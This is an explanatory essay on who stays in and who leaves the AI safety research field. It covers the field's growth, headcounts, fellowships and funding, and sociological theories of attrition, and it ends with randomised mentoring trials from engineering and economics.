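# Who stays and who leaves in the AI safety research community

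## The AI safety field and what counts as staying or leaving

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially advanced ones. It began with alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and now also includes tests for dangerous abilities, the study of how models work inside, and proposals for laws and standards. Thousands of people apply to enter the field every year, many through short funded training programmes. Some of those who get in leave later. Because the field is so small, the people who stay largely decide what it studies.

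*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sorts AI safety research into three groups. The first consists of arguments about how harm could arise, such as the argument that a system with long-range goals would tend to gather resources and resist interference. The second is empirical study of existing models, such as red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model as a malicious user would. The third is work to prevent harm directly, by filtering training data, screening outputs, or finding ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

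The AI safety field has no agreed boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. This includes work on biased algorithms and privacy as fully as work on machines that escape human control. They also show that practitioners often define the field more narrowly, as work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Research on present harms such as bias is usually called AI ethics and has largely separate venues and authors. Careful observers can therefore disagree about whether someone ever worked in AI safety, let alone whether they have left.

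### From a small circle to a profession

Modern alignment research goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers credit his writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought concerns about AI risk to academic readers, first with a 2003 paper that popularised the thought experiment of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and later with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

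Meetings and institutes came next. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico a landmark. Several thousand AI researchers signed the principles that came out of another meeting, at Asilomar in January 2017. Between the two meetings, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise dates the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s. One person who was around in 2015 remembers at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reports that the field still had no conference of its own in 2021, only workshops and panels at the big machine-learning conferences.

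Much of the field's early money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2023) describes how effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) and students of existential risk merged into one community with its own forums, career advisers and prizes. The typical recruit it describes is a computer science undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a tech company. In 2022 the community received a large amount of money from the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but the community continued without it.

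Mainstream academics were slower to take AI safety seriously. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed it as "very fringe". Conference papers show how quickly that changed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The largest relative increase was from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

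### Where people work, and how many there are

Four kinds of employer account for most of the jobs. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run safety teams, some of which can work on models that no one else can access. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests what frontier models can do, offer more freedom from commercial pressure and are funded mainly by donations. Universities offer even more autonomy but much less pay. The average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Governments entered the field last, with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

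The fullest public headcount, from September 2025, lists about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, chiefly governance, policy and advocacy. The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also estimated a total of 400 in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* (2023), with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and perhaps 800 more people in complementary roles.

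The 2025 method was to list organisations, 70 of them technical, and guess the number of full-time safety staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Some of the guesses were probably too low. A member of CHAI put its technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10. The list also left out most Chinese institutes and most academics who do safety work without calling it that. But it included 25 people at a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter of the work concerns advanced AI. Overall, the list probably undercounts the field, and looser estimates run to a few thousand people. By spring 2026, people who study hiring in the field were still asking for a reliable figure for that year.

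On the same data, technical staff grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025 and non-technical staff by about 30%. The technical figure is probably too low, because the calculation gives each organisation its 2025 staff in every year since its founding. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. Comparing the totals for 2022 and 2025 gives about 40% a year, but some of that rise comes from organisations that the earlier count missed. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, the largest fellowship in the field, puts growth in the number of working researchers at 25% a year and growth in applications to MATS at 80%. His estimate for researchers is close to the 21% figure, but he also supplied data on organisations for the headcount, so the two are not fully independent.

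None of these growth rates reveals how many people leave. If arrivals in a year equal a share *a* of the field's size and departures a share *e*, the field grows by

*g* = *a* − *e*.

Growth of 21% on 600 technical workers adds 126 people. That net gain could come from 156 people arriving and 30 leaving (*e* = 5%), or from 246 arriving and 120 leaving (*e* = 20%). The field would be a very different place to build a career in each case.

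### Routes in, and who pays

Many newcomers begin with an introductory course or a student group. Engineers can take ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that pays for travel, lodging and meals. ARENA also puts its whole curriculum online for people who don't get a place.

The next step is usually a fellowship, a funded programme of several months that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. For its summer 2026 round, MATS offered 12 weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, and housing and meals. About three quarters of fellows go on to a paid extension of 6 to 12 months. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists several more fellowships, including LASR Labs in London (13 weeks, £15,000) and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley (five months at $8,400 a month). The selective full-time programmes take roughly 3 to 10% of applicants,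 and Anthropic's fellowship takes about 1.6% of more than 2,000. MATS's acceptance rate has fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3%, according to the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*.

Fellowships were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, around twice the number counted in the whole field in 2025. The counted field cannot have absorbed most of them if it grew at close to its measured rate. Some fellows may attend two programmes, return to a degree, or do safety work in places that headcounts miss, and the rest have presumably gone elsewhere.

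A doctorate is the slower way into the field, and universities have plenty of candidates now that the subject is popular. Some people skip training and go straight to a job at a company or non-profit. Newer schemes pay proper salaries to people in mid-career. The MATS Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months of independent research and takes up to 30 people a year. Anthropic runs a paid residency of up to six months for established technical leaders.

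AI companies pay for their own staff and fellows. Most of the remaining money comes from donors worried about advanced AI, since public science agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research. The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, counted more than $205 million in Coefficient's grants for work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) also names employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation as funders, and suspects that the field's older private donors also hold much of their wealth in AI. If that is right, a crash in the value of AI companies would cut stipends and non-profit salaries at once, and people would leave for reasons unrelated to mentors or colleagues.

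### Three kinds of exit

A retention rate is the share of a defined group still working in the field after a stated time. If *N* people finish a fellowship and *n* of them work in the field two years later, the two-year rate is *n*/*N*. Calculating the rate requires deciding who belongs to the group, when to start measuring time, and what counts as working in the field. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security". This figure covers a defined group but has no fixed follow-up time, so it can combine people who finished a few months ago with people who finished years earlier.

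"Leaving" has three meanings that are easily confused. People leave an employer when they stop working for it, whatever they do next. They leave research when they move to other work, which may still be safety work, such as making grants or advising a ministry. They leave the field when they stop working to prevent serious harm from AI.

Any of the three can happen without the other two. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and then became head of safety at the American government's centre, so he left two employers while staying in the field. A safety researcher who transfers to a product team at the same company leaves the field but keeps the same employer, so staff-turnover figures don't include the move.

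### Four hard cases

A safety researcher who moves from an AI company to an evaluator, an organisation that tests other people's models, leaves her employer but stays in the field. If she still designs experiments, she also stays in research. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers made such a move. Researchers who do so may still disappear from publication counts. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, only 11 were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities and 13 about auditing or third-party evaluation, so evaluators presumably publish most of their work outside the main conferences. A search by employer is more likely to find these researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gathers safety papers from a list of 35 organisations, including METR, and from named individuals.

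A fellow who takes a capabilities job, one whose main aim is to make AI systems more capable, has left the field, though he may well still be doing research. It is hard to tell which jobs those are. Kidd discussed the blurred line between safety and capabilities work in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Training a model on human preferences, for example, reduces harmful answers and also makes the product more useful. A fellow who does this may say in good faith that he works on safety, while someone coding his job title from LinkedIn may record him as having left the field. MATS's phrase "safety/security" could well cover an engineer who protects an AI company's models from theft, but a stricter definition of safety research would exclude that engineer.

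The academic who stops using the label "safety" has made no exit at all if the aim of her work is the same. Studies that depend on vocabulary will tend to record one. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and scored each paper as

safety matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches).

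Roytburg and Miller give a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term a score of 0.75, then score authors by aggregating their papers. An academic who stops using the safety terms moves towards the ethics end of the scale, and if her papers match no keyword she drops out of the data. The choice of category matters as much as the choice of words. Roytburg and Miller's safety class includes robustness, the study of whether models work reliably under unusual or hostile inputs, whereas Silva and Oduro put general robustness work in a separate class, so a professor who moves from alignment to robustness stays in the first data set but leaves the second.

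Unfunded independent researchers who still post are the hardest to classify as staying or leaving. They have no employer to leave, and they have not left research. A post can be a real publication in this field, because many alignment researchers put their findings first, or only, on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community. But "still working in the field" doesn't specify a number of hours. A headcount in full-time equivalents would count each of them as a fraction of a person, if it included them at all, though the 2025 count did list a couple of lone researchers as one-person organisations. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, explaining his earlier count in a comment on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), said that he included only people working directly on safety and excluded those still building their skills. By that rule, an unfunded year counts as staying if the researcher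 spends it producing results rather than studying for the next application.

If these four people were one cohort, its retention rate a year later would depend on how it was measured. Judged by the aim of their work, three of the four are still in the field, a rate of 75%. A count of staff at specialist safety organisations might include only the woman at the evaluator, a rate of 25%. A keyword search of the main conferences could easily miss all four.

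## What sociology predicts about membership in new fields

A retention rate doesn't explain why people stayed. Since the 1960s, sociologists have proposed theories about who joins a group or who stays in it, mostly after studying university science and large companies. None of these theories is specifically about AI safety, and most of their claims could turn out to be false for this field.

### How a movement gathers members

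Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new research programme as a kind of social movement, in which people work together to pursue a line of research that other scientists resist. They call these movements political because a successful one shifts jobs, money and attention from one set of people to another. They also hold that these movements are temporary.

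"A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements" (Frickel and Gross, 2005) offers four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a discipline are already unhappy with its main ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it can get funding, posts and prestige. It does better if it has many places where members repeatedly meet potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and university departments. Its success also depends on whether members can describe their ideas in terms that matter to people already working in the discipline.

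AI safety fits the propositions about resources and meeting places fairly well, since it has had generous donors, student groups and fellowships. It fits less well with the proposition that new fields emerge when high-status researchers are dissatisfied. Yudkowsky had no academic standing when he founded MIRI, and eminent computer scientists such as Stuart Russell became involved much later. Dating the movement's emergence to the mid-2010s, when such people joined, would improve the fit, but it would make the proposition true by definition unless someone can date the start without looking at who was in the movement.

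The collapse of FTX's Future Fund was a rough test of the proposition about resources. The number of technical staff still doubled between 2022 and 2025, but other donors remained, so this growth does not contradict the theory. If those donors had also left and the field had still grown, that would have counted against it. The proposition about meeting places is easier to test. It is wrong for this field if AI safety recruits and keeps people equally well in cities with and without fellowships or student groups.

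Some of the people who built AI safety knew the theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014), who then ran MIRI, interviewed Frickel for its website and asked him who might use such research. Frickel suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field. He compared the theory to a recipe for expert collective action, though one still under development. He also rejected the common belief that the best new ideas drive science, arguing that ideas succeed when their supporters build networks and alliances. Nothing in the interview indicates that MIRI followed the recipe. Still, if field-builders did organise along these lines, that would partly explain a good match between the theory and the field's history.

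Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for a set of conditions that help or hinder movements, and that the theory doesn't explain how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. Frickel himself told Muehlhauser that case studies, the usual evidence so far, cannot settle how movements behave in general, and that he wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries. This gap matters for retention because the four propositions concern whether whole movements succeed, and a movement can succeed while half its members leave every few years.

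### Credit, connections and early luck

Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) deals more directly with individual careers. It draws on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

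A pair of genetics papers illustrates the Matthew effect. Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby did the work together, published both papers in the same issue of a journal and took turns as first author. Other scientists cited the paper that listed Hubby first about 310 times and the one that listed Lewontin first about 525 times. Lewontin was already well known to the geneticists who read the journal, and the two men attributed the difference to this effect. But Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, so readers may have cared more about the results.

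Credit affects who stays because recognition brings a better post, and the post brings equipment, time and able colleagues, all of which make further success more likely. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton calls this process cumulative advantage and says that it widens the gap between the haves and have-nots until something dampens it. He and Zuckerman had proposed that productive scientists who win recognition tend to stay in research, while those whose output falls tend to move into other scientific roles, such as administration, and so leave research but not the field. Merton also suspected that some slow starters get stuck in places with few resources and drop out of science early.

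Merton's data on slow starters came from Jonathan and Stephen Cole, who studied 120 university physicists. Thirty of them had begun slowly, and five of the thirty later became highly productive. Merton remarks that one can call this "only" five or "as many as" 17%. A bigger difficulty is that all 120 had jobs as university physicists, so the sample excluded anyone who had left after a slow start, and those are the people the hypothesis is about.

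Zuckerman's figures on elite universities have a similar weakness. The leading American universities kept 70% of the future Nobel laureates they had trained, compared with 28% of their other doctoral graduates. The gap could be due to cumulative advantage, or the universities could just have been good at spotting talent.

The theory of cumulative advantage predicts that small early differences have lasting effects on who stays in AI safety. If two equally able people apply for a fellowship and only one narrowly gets in, she gains a mentor, a paper and a reference, and should be more likely than the other to be working in the field a few years later. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would not test this, because the selectors were trying to pick the abler people. Studies of mentorship and scientists' career survival have the same problem. It would be better to compare applicants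 just above and just below the cut-off. If equal shares of both groups were still in the field five years later, the prediction would have failed in a case where the effect should be easiest to find.

Merton argued that institutions that reward early promise do the most harm to late developers from poor families, because richer families can keep their late developers in education until their ability shows. In a field of short fellowships, the equivalent would be an applicant who can't afford six months without pay between programmes.

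Cumulative advantage also depends on whom a researcher knows. Derek Price revived the seventeenth-century phrase "invisible college" to describe informal groups of scientists who work on similar problems and are few enough to keep up with each other's work through personal contact. Diana Crane's *Invisible Colleges* (1972) examined one specialty in rural sociology and another in mathematics. She found clusters of collaborators linked through a few very productive people, surrounded by many authors who contributed once or twice and moved on. In her account, a specialty grows quickly while the central figures recruit and train newcomers. Later it splits into narrower topics or runs out of interesting problems, and membership falls.

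AI safety has probably outgrown its original invisible college. The 30 or so people who did research on existential risk in 2015 formed 435 possible pairs, and it is easy to imagine that most of them had met. The 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount formed about 600,000. Crane's work suggests that in a field that large, a newcomer's prospects depend on reaching one of the well-connected clusters, and that those who never reach one will often publish once and never again. Ahmed and colleagues describe an epistemic culture in AI safety, with shared forums and career advisers, that sounds like an invisible college. But the prediction about staying is wrong if newcomers without ties to a cluster last as long as equally productive newcomers who have them.

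### Why groups grow alike

In *The people make the place* (1987), the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that companies get their character from their members through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them. The organisation then picks applicants who resemble its current members, and recruits who turn out not to fit leave. After enough rounds, the members are much alike, often in ways that go back to the founder.

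Only attrition concerns retention, and it may contribute little to how alike a field's members are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people are interested in a field and half of them share its prevailing outlook. If 40% of the like-minded and 20% of the others apply, the field gets 200 like-minded applicants and 100 others. If selectors then take 10% of the like-minded applicants and 5% of the others, the new cohort has 20 like-minded members and 5 others, so it is 80% like-minded before anyone quits. Someone who saw only the resulting group could easily blame a hostile workplace for a pattern that recruitment had produced.

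Members can also grow alike by changing their minds after they join. To distinguish this from Schneider's cycle, researchers would have to record people's views on arrival and then follow them. His model predicts that leavers started further from the group's typical view than stayers did. If the two groups held the same views on arrival, attrition could not have made the members alike.

Schneider's model describes single organisations, but a field contains many. A governance researcher who feels out of place among engineers at one non-profit can move to a think tank full of people like herself. Both organisations then become more uniform, while the field stays as varied. The field narrows only if people who don't fit in at one organisation don't fit in at the others either. That is more likely when the organisations share founders, donors or a social circle.

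Fast growth can also work against the cycle. If news coverage or a change in the technology attracts a new kind of applicant, each year's cohort may be more varied than the last, even if misfits keep leaving. Steadily widening disagreement among AI safety researchers would therefore count against the model, at least as a description of the field today.

### Being one of a few

Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1977), in *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, argues that the relative numbers of different types of people in a group shape how they treat one another. Her evidence came from a multinational company with a sales force of 300, of whom 20 were women. She calls a group "skewed" when one type of person greatly outnumbers the other, and she calls the few "tokens". In a "tilted" group, the minority is roughly 20 to 35%, according to Psych Safety's *Men and Women of the Corporation*. Groups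 with a larger minority than that are balanced.

Kanter argued that tokens face three problems. Everyone notices them, so they feel pressure to perform and to represent their whole category. The majority becomes more conscious of what its members have in common and shuts tokens out of informal networks. Colleagues also see tokens as examples of a type and push them into stereotyped roles. Kanter thought rarity caused all three problems, whatever the token's sex. If so, the theory should also apply to the only policy specialist on a team of engineers.

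Critics doubt that rarity alone is enough to harm a minority. Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues (2006), in *Tokens in the Tower*, review studies of men in jobs dominated by women, such as nursing, and find that token men largely escape the harm and sometimes win promotion more easily. They conclude that the effects appear mainly when the minority also has low status and is entering an occupation that people think unsuitable for it. Some of the research they review suggests that adding more members of the minority makes matters worse for a while, because the majority feels threatened and discriminates more until the minority reaches about 30 to 40%. *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace* likewise finds little evidence that hiring more women is enough to give them equal conditions on the job.

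Direct tests have given mixed results. Izraeli's *Sex Effects or Structural Effects?* compared union committees in Israel and found that Kanter's effects were stronger in skewed committees than in balanced ones, though sex also had an effect of its own. Hewstone and colleagues ran two studies of academics in departments with different proportions of women. In the first, the proportion of women affected only one measure, how alike people thought the members of each sex were. Both men and women thought women were more alike than men were, and this tendency was stronger in both groups where women were scarcest. This gives some support to Kanter's point about stereotyping, but it does not show that anyone left.

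*Women's persistence in undergraduate majors* (1991), a study of American undergraduates, reports that women who felt more pressure to perform were less likely to persist in their subject, as Kanter's theory implies. But women in more gender-balanced subjects were the most likely to be considering a change, which is the opposite of what she predicted. Perhaps women who choose male-dominated subjects are unusually determined to begin with. Women who were considering a change also may not have gone on to make one.

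Kanter's theory applies to the proportions within each AI safety team, which can be much more extreme than those in the field as a whole. If women were 27% of the field and teams of six formed at random, nearly half the teams would have one woman or none. Kanter's theory predicts higher exit from those teams than from balanced ones. If her critics are right about status, a lone woman would be more likely to leave, but a lone man in a team of women would not. Equal exit rates across all types of team would be evidence against both views.

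### Leaving or complaining

A researcher who is unhappy with her organisation can leave or try to change it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and examined how they affect each other. Voice includes complaining, arguing and organising from within. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even when lorries began to compete with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain.

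Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken voice. The members who care most about quality and have the best alternatives leave early, so the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty holds some of them back and gives complaint time to work. Hirschman also described members who stay because they think things would get worse without them, and who would still have to live with the harm the organisation did if they left. He had in mind officials who stayed in the American government during the Vietnam War despite their doubts. He worried that this reasoning could keep people in place long after their dissent had stopped having an effect.

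A safety researcher at an AI company can reason the same way. If she thinks the company is dangerous, she has a reason to leave and a reason to stay and influence it. Hirschman's theory predicts that safety researchers will usually object internally before they resign, and that those with good offers elsewhere will leave sooner. The theory would look weak if most of those who left had never complained, or if people with no other offers left just as readily. Both are hard to check because internal objections, unlike many resignations, are usually private.

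### How entry and exit set a field's make-up

Most of these theories predict that some kinds of people leave more often than others. How much that changes the field depends on how fast it is growing, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a group within the field has *N* members, *E* people join it in a year, and a share *d* of its members leave. If the whole field grows steadily at rate *g* and its mix stays constant, the group grows at *g* too. Next year's members are those who stayed plus those who joined:

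*N*(1 + *g*) = *N*(1 − *d*) + *E*

*N* = *E*/(*g* + *d*)

Suppose 30 women and 70 men enter a field each year, 15% of the women and 10% of the men leave each year, and the field grows by 25% a year. The growth rate matches Ryan Kidd's estimate for AI safety researchers, but the other figures are invented. The field would then have 30/(0.25 + 0.15) = 75 women and 70/(0.25 + 0.10) = 200 men, so about 27% of its members would be women. Without growth, it would have 30/0.15 = 200 women and 70/0.10 = 700 men, and about 22% would be women.

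| Yearly growth | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55 | 140 | 28.0% |
| 25% | 75 | 200 | 27.3% |
| 10% | 120 | 350 | 25.5% |
| 0% | 200 | 700 | 22.2% |

Women leave at 1.5 times the rate of men in every row, but when growth is high, the gender mix of the membership stays close to that of new arrivals because so many members are new. At 25% growth, each year's arrivals equal 36% of the existing membership, compared with 11% in a field that isn't growing, so unequal exit rates have had less time to change the mix.

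The best way to raise a low share of women therefore depends on the growth rate. At 25% growth, raising women's share of entrants from 30% to 35% adds 4.8 percentage points to their share of members, while cutting their exit rate to the men's level adds 2.7. Without growth, the same change in entrants adds 4.2 points, while equalizing exit rates adds 7.8.

A slowdown would also take years to show. Suppose the field in the example has been growing at 25% a year and then its intake freezes at 100 people a year. Women's share drifts from 27.3% to 26.3% after five years and 25.0% after ten. A survey of a few hundred people could easily miss that change, since its margin of error would be about five points. A survey could also miss unequal exit, because a field with 27% women might have 30% women among its entrants and a serious retention problem, or 27% among its entrants and no such problem.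 Distinguishing these cases requires records that follow people over time.

The model is crude. It gives a newcomer and a ten-year veteran the same chance of leaving, although people often leave soon after they arrive. It also treats entry and exit as independent, whereas women who hear that other women are leaving may decide not to apply. In that case, part of the damage from a bad climate would show up as low entry.

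### Outside universities and ordinary firms

These theories may not fit AI safety well, because they come from different settings. Merton studied scientists with university posts, Kanter studied a corporation and Schneider wrote about organisations with ordinary personnel departments. AI safety relies much more on fellowships, a few donors and a community that is also many members' social circle. However, Frickel told Muehlhauser of work that extends his own to expert knowledge outside universities, and AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework* recommends Schneider's model for remote teams and online communities. The latter is an untested suggestion for teaching and research.

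Cumulative advantage might well be stronger in such a setting. Merton guessed that several forces keep rich universities from ending up with everything: talented juniors get tired of working in a famous person's shadow, less wealthy universities put their money into a few departments and compete for good people, and governments deliberately spread their grants around. These forces require many independent sources of jobs and money. A physicist rejected by one department can apply to dozens of others that decide for themselves, but an independent alignment researcher rejected by the largest donor has fewer places to go, and the people there may know and trust the donor's judgement.

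Selection and attrition are also hard to tell apart in AI safety. A professor passes her last big selection when she gets tenure in mid-career, but a newcomer to AI safety may need a fellowship, an extension, a grant and then a job within two or three years. If a group had to pass three selections in a row, each at the 75% rate of MATS's extension, 42% would remain, and the other 58% would count as departures even if none of them had wanted to go. Schneider described attrition as people quitting because they fit poorly, but some of the people who "leave" AI safety may have just stopped getting funded.

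Merton's account of reward also depends on open publication. He argued that a scientist comes to own a discovery by giving it away, because other scientists can credit only what they have seen, and he warned that growing secrecy would change how science works. Much of the safety work inside AI companies goes unpublished, and many independent researchers publish on forums that university hiring committees don't read, so recognition in AI safety probably depends more on word of mouth. That would make the informal ties Crane described more important than they were in the specialties she studied, and put people without them at a greater disadvantage.

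Hirschman's theory needs the least adjustment, since he meant it for firms, political parties and states. But exit is unusually easy for a technical safety researcher. An astronomer who leaves astronomy usually has to learn another trade, while an alignment researcher can often take a capabilities job with the skills she already has, sometimes at the same company and for more money. Friends and convictions make leaving harder. A person who joined the field through effective altruism may live with colleagues and believe that the work is the most important in the world. Losing those friends and that work could be far worse for her than losing a salary, so she may stay through treatment that would drive out a less committed person.

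## What experiments and career records in other sciences show about mentoring

Mentoring could help people stay for several of the reasons these theories give. A mentor can provide an early advantage, introduce a newcomer to a cluster of collaborators, or make the only woman on a team feel less alone. But people with good mentors may be people who would have stayed anyway. Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017), in *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences*, complain that most research on mentoring cannot separate these two explanations. Participants usually knew they had signed up for mentoring, often chose their own mentors, and then rated how much it had helped them. Many studies had no comparison group, or a poor one.

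### Mentors assigned by lottery

Dennehy and Dasgupta avoided these problems by running a trial that assigned mentors at random. They recruited 150 women who planned to major in engineering at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where women made up 16% of engineering students. They gave 52 a female mentor, 51 a male mentor and 47 no mentor. The mentors were older engineering students who had half a day's training and met each mentee about four times over a year, for roughly an hour each time. The mentees did not know the study was about mentoring.

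At the end of the year, all the women with female mentors were still in engineering, compared with 82% of those with male mentors and 89% of those with none. Dennehy and Dasgupta give the effect size as 0.48 standard deviations, which is moderate. That figure matches the percentages only if it compares women with female mentors to the other two groups combined. The comparison with no mentor matters more for deciding whether to set up a mentoring programme, but it depends on only five women who left, all from the 47 without mentors. None of the 52 with female mentors left. If mentoring had no effect, all five leavers would fall in the group without mentors about 2% of the time.

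Male mentors did not improve retention, although mentees met them as often and found them just as supportive. Female mentors improved retention, but not by raising grades. In its 2021 review of *Female peer mentors early in college*, the What Works Clearinghouse gave the trial its highest rating for design and reported average first-year grades of 3.11 with mentors and 3.09 without. Women who felt that they belonged in engineering and could do it were more likely to stay, and Dennehy and Dasgupta think female mentors worked by protecting those feelings. This is plausible, but only the mentors were assigned at random, and a student may feel out of place because she has already decided to change subject.

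Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta (2022), in *Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts*, followed the same women until a year after graduation.

| Outcome | Female mentor | Male mentor | No mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In engineering after one year | 100% | 82% | 89% |
| Engineering internship | 82% | 65% | 61% |
| Engineering degree | 79% | 71% | 66% |
| Degree in any science, technology or maths subject | 92% | 78% | 81% |

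The difference in engineering degrees was not statistically significant, but the gap between women with female mentors and women with no mentor was 11 percentage points after one year and 13 at graduation, by which time many more women in every group had left. With about 50 women in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gap runs from about −5 to +30, so the trial is consistent with either a large lasting effect or no lasting effect.

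The result for science degrees in general is somewhat stronger, but it is significant only when women with female mentors are compared with those with male mentors or with the other two groups combined. The difference between women with female mentors and those with no mentor could easily be chance (*p* = 0.09). The percentages imply that 11 women with female mentors did not finish in engineering, and that seven of them took a degree in another science. Whether those seven count as retained depends on how broadly the field is defined.

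The degree results are more reliable than the survey results because they come from university transcripts for all 150 women, while only a third of the women answered the survey in their third year. Among those who answered over the years, women who had had a female mentor reported that their confidence held steady, and the others reported that it fell.

### Two days with senior economists

The second trial followed women who already had doctorates, most of them in academic jobs. The American Economic Association's CeMENT programme ran two-day workshops for junior female economists from research universities. Groups of four or five participants and one or two senior women in their area spent about an hour on each participant's paper or grant proposal. Panels covered publishing, grants, teaching and how tenure decisions work. There were more applicants than places, so the organisers chose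 by lottery among the eligible applicants in each research area.

Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, traced 365 applicants from the six workshops held between 2004 and 2014. They recorded where the women were working in autumn 2018, four to fourteen years after each lottery. Of the 163 women who lost the lottery, 28 reapplied and got into a later workshop. Simply comparing women who attended with women who didn't would therefore have undone the randomisation, because those who tried again may have been unusually determined. Ginther and colleagues used the original lottery results instead. In simplified form,

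effect of attending = (difference in outcome between winners and losers) ÷ (difference in attendance between winners and losers).

All the winners attended, and 17% of the losers eventually did too, so attendance differed by 83 percentage points. If the share with a certain kind of job were 9 points higher among winners than among losers, the effect of attending would be 9/0.83, or about 11 points.

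| Position in autumn 2018 | Average for all 365 | Effect of attending (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74% | +11.0 | 0 to +22 |
| Tenure anywhere | 55% | −5.3 | −17 to +6 |
| Tenure at a top-50 department | 13% | +9.3 | +1 to +17 |
| Tenure at an unranked department | 19% | −12.0 | −22 to −2 |
| Job outside academia | 23% | −9.5 | −20 to +1 |

The workshops seem to have kept more women on the academic career track, though the interval only just excludes zero. They did not increase the number who had tenure, but attendees with tenure were more likely to hold it at a highly ranked department and less likely to hold it at an unranked one. Women who attended also published about 1.6 more papers before tenure, on an average of 7.3. They received 0.15 more grants, but that difference could be due to chance.

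These gains are smaller than the early ones. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported that after five years the first workshop's participants were ahead by three publications and 0.4 grants. That estimate came from one group of about 80 women, and first estimates from small groups often shrink when more people are added. Estimates from a fellowship's first cohort are likely to shrink in the same way.

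When Ginther and colleagues held publications and grants constant, the effect on tenure at a top-50 department fell by about a third. They suggest that contacts, role models and knowledge of how the system works may explain the rest. Many participants stayed in touch for years and asked each other for advice, so the treatment probably lasted much longer than two days.

Even a perfect lottery can't show whether such a programme increases retention across a whole profession. Top departments have a limited number of posts, so if a workshop helps one economist get a post, someone else does not get it. The same could happen in AI safety if mentoring helps a fellow get a job that another competent person would have taken. Mentoring raises the field's retention only if it keeps people who would have left by choice, or if employers create jobs when they meet good candidates.

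### How able students make a mentor look good

Universities seldom assign doctoral supervisors at random, so most evidence about longer mentoring comes from career records. These records cover hundreds of thousands of people, but in most of them students and supervisors chose each other, and that choice alone can produce an apparent mentoring effect.

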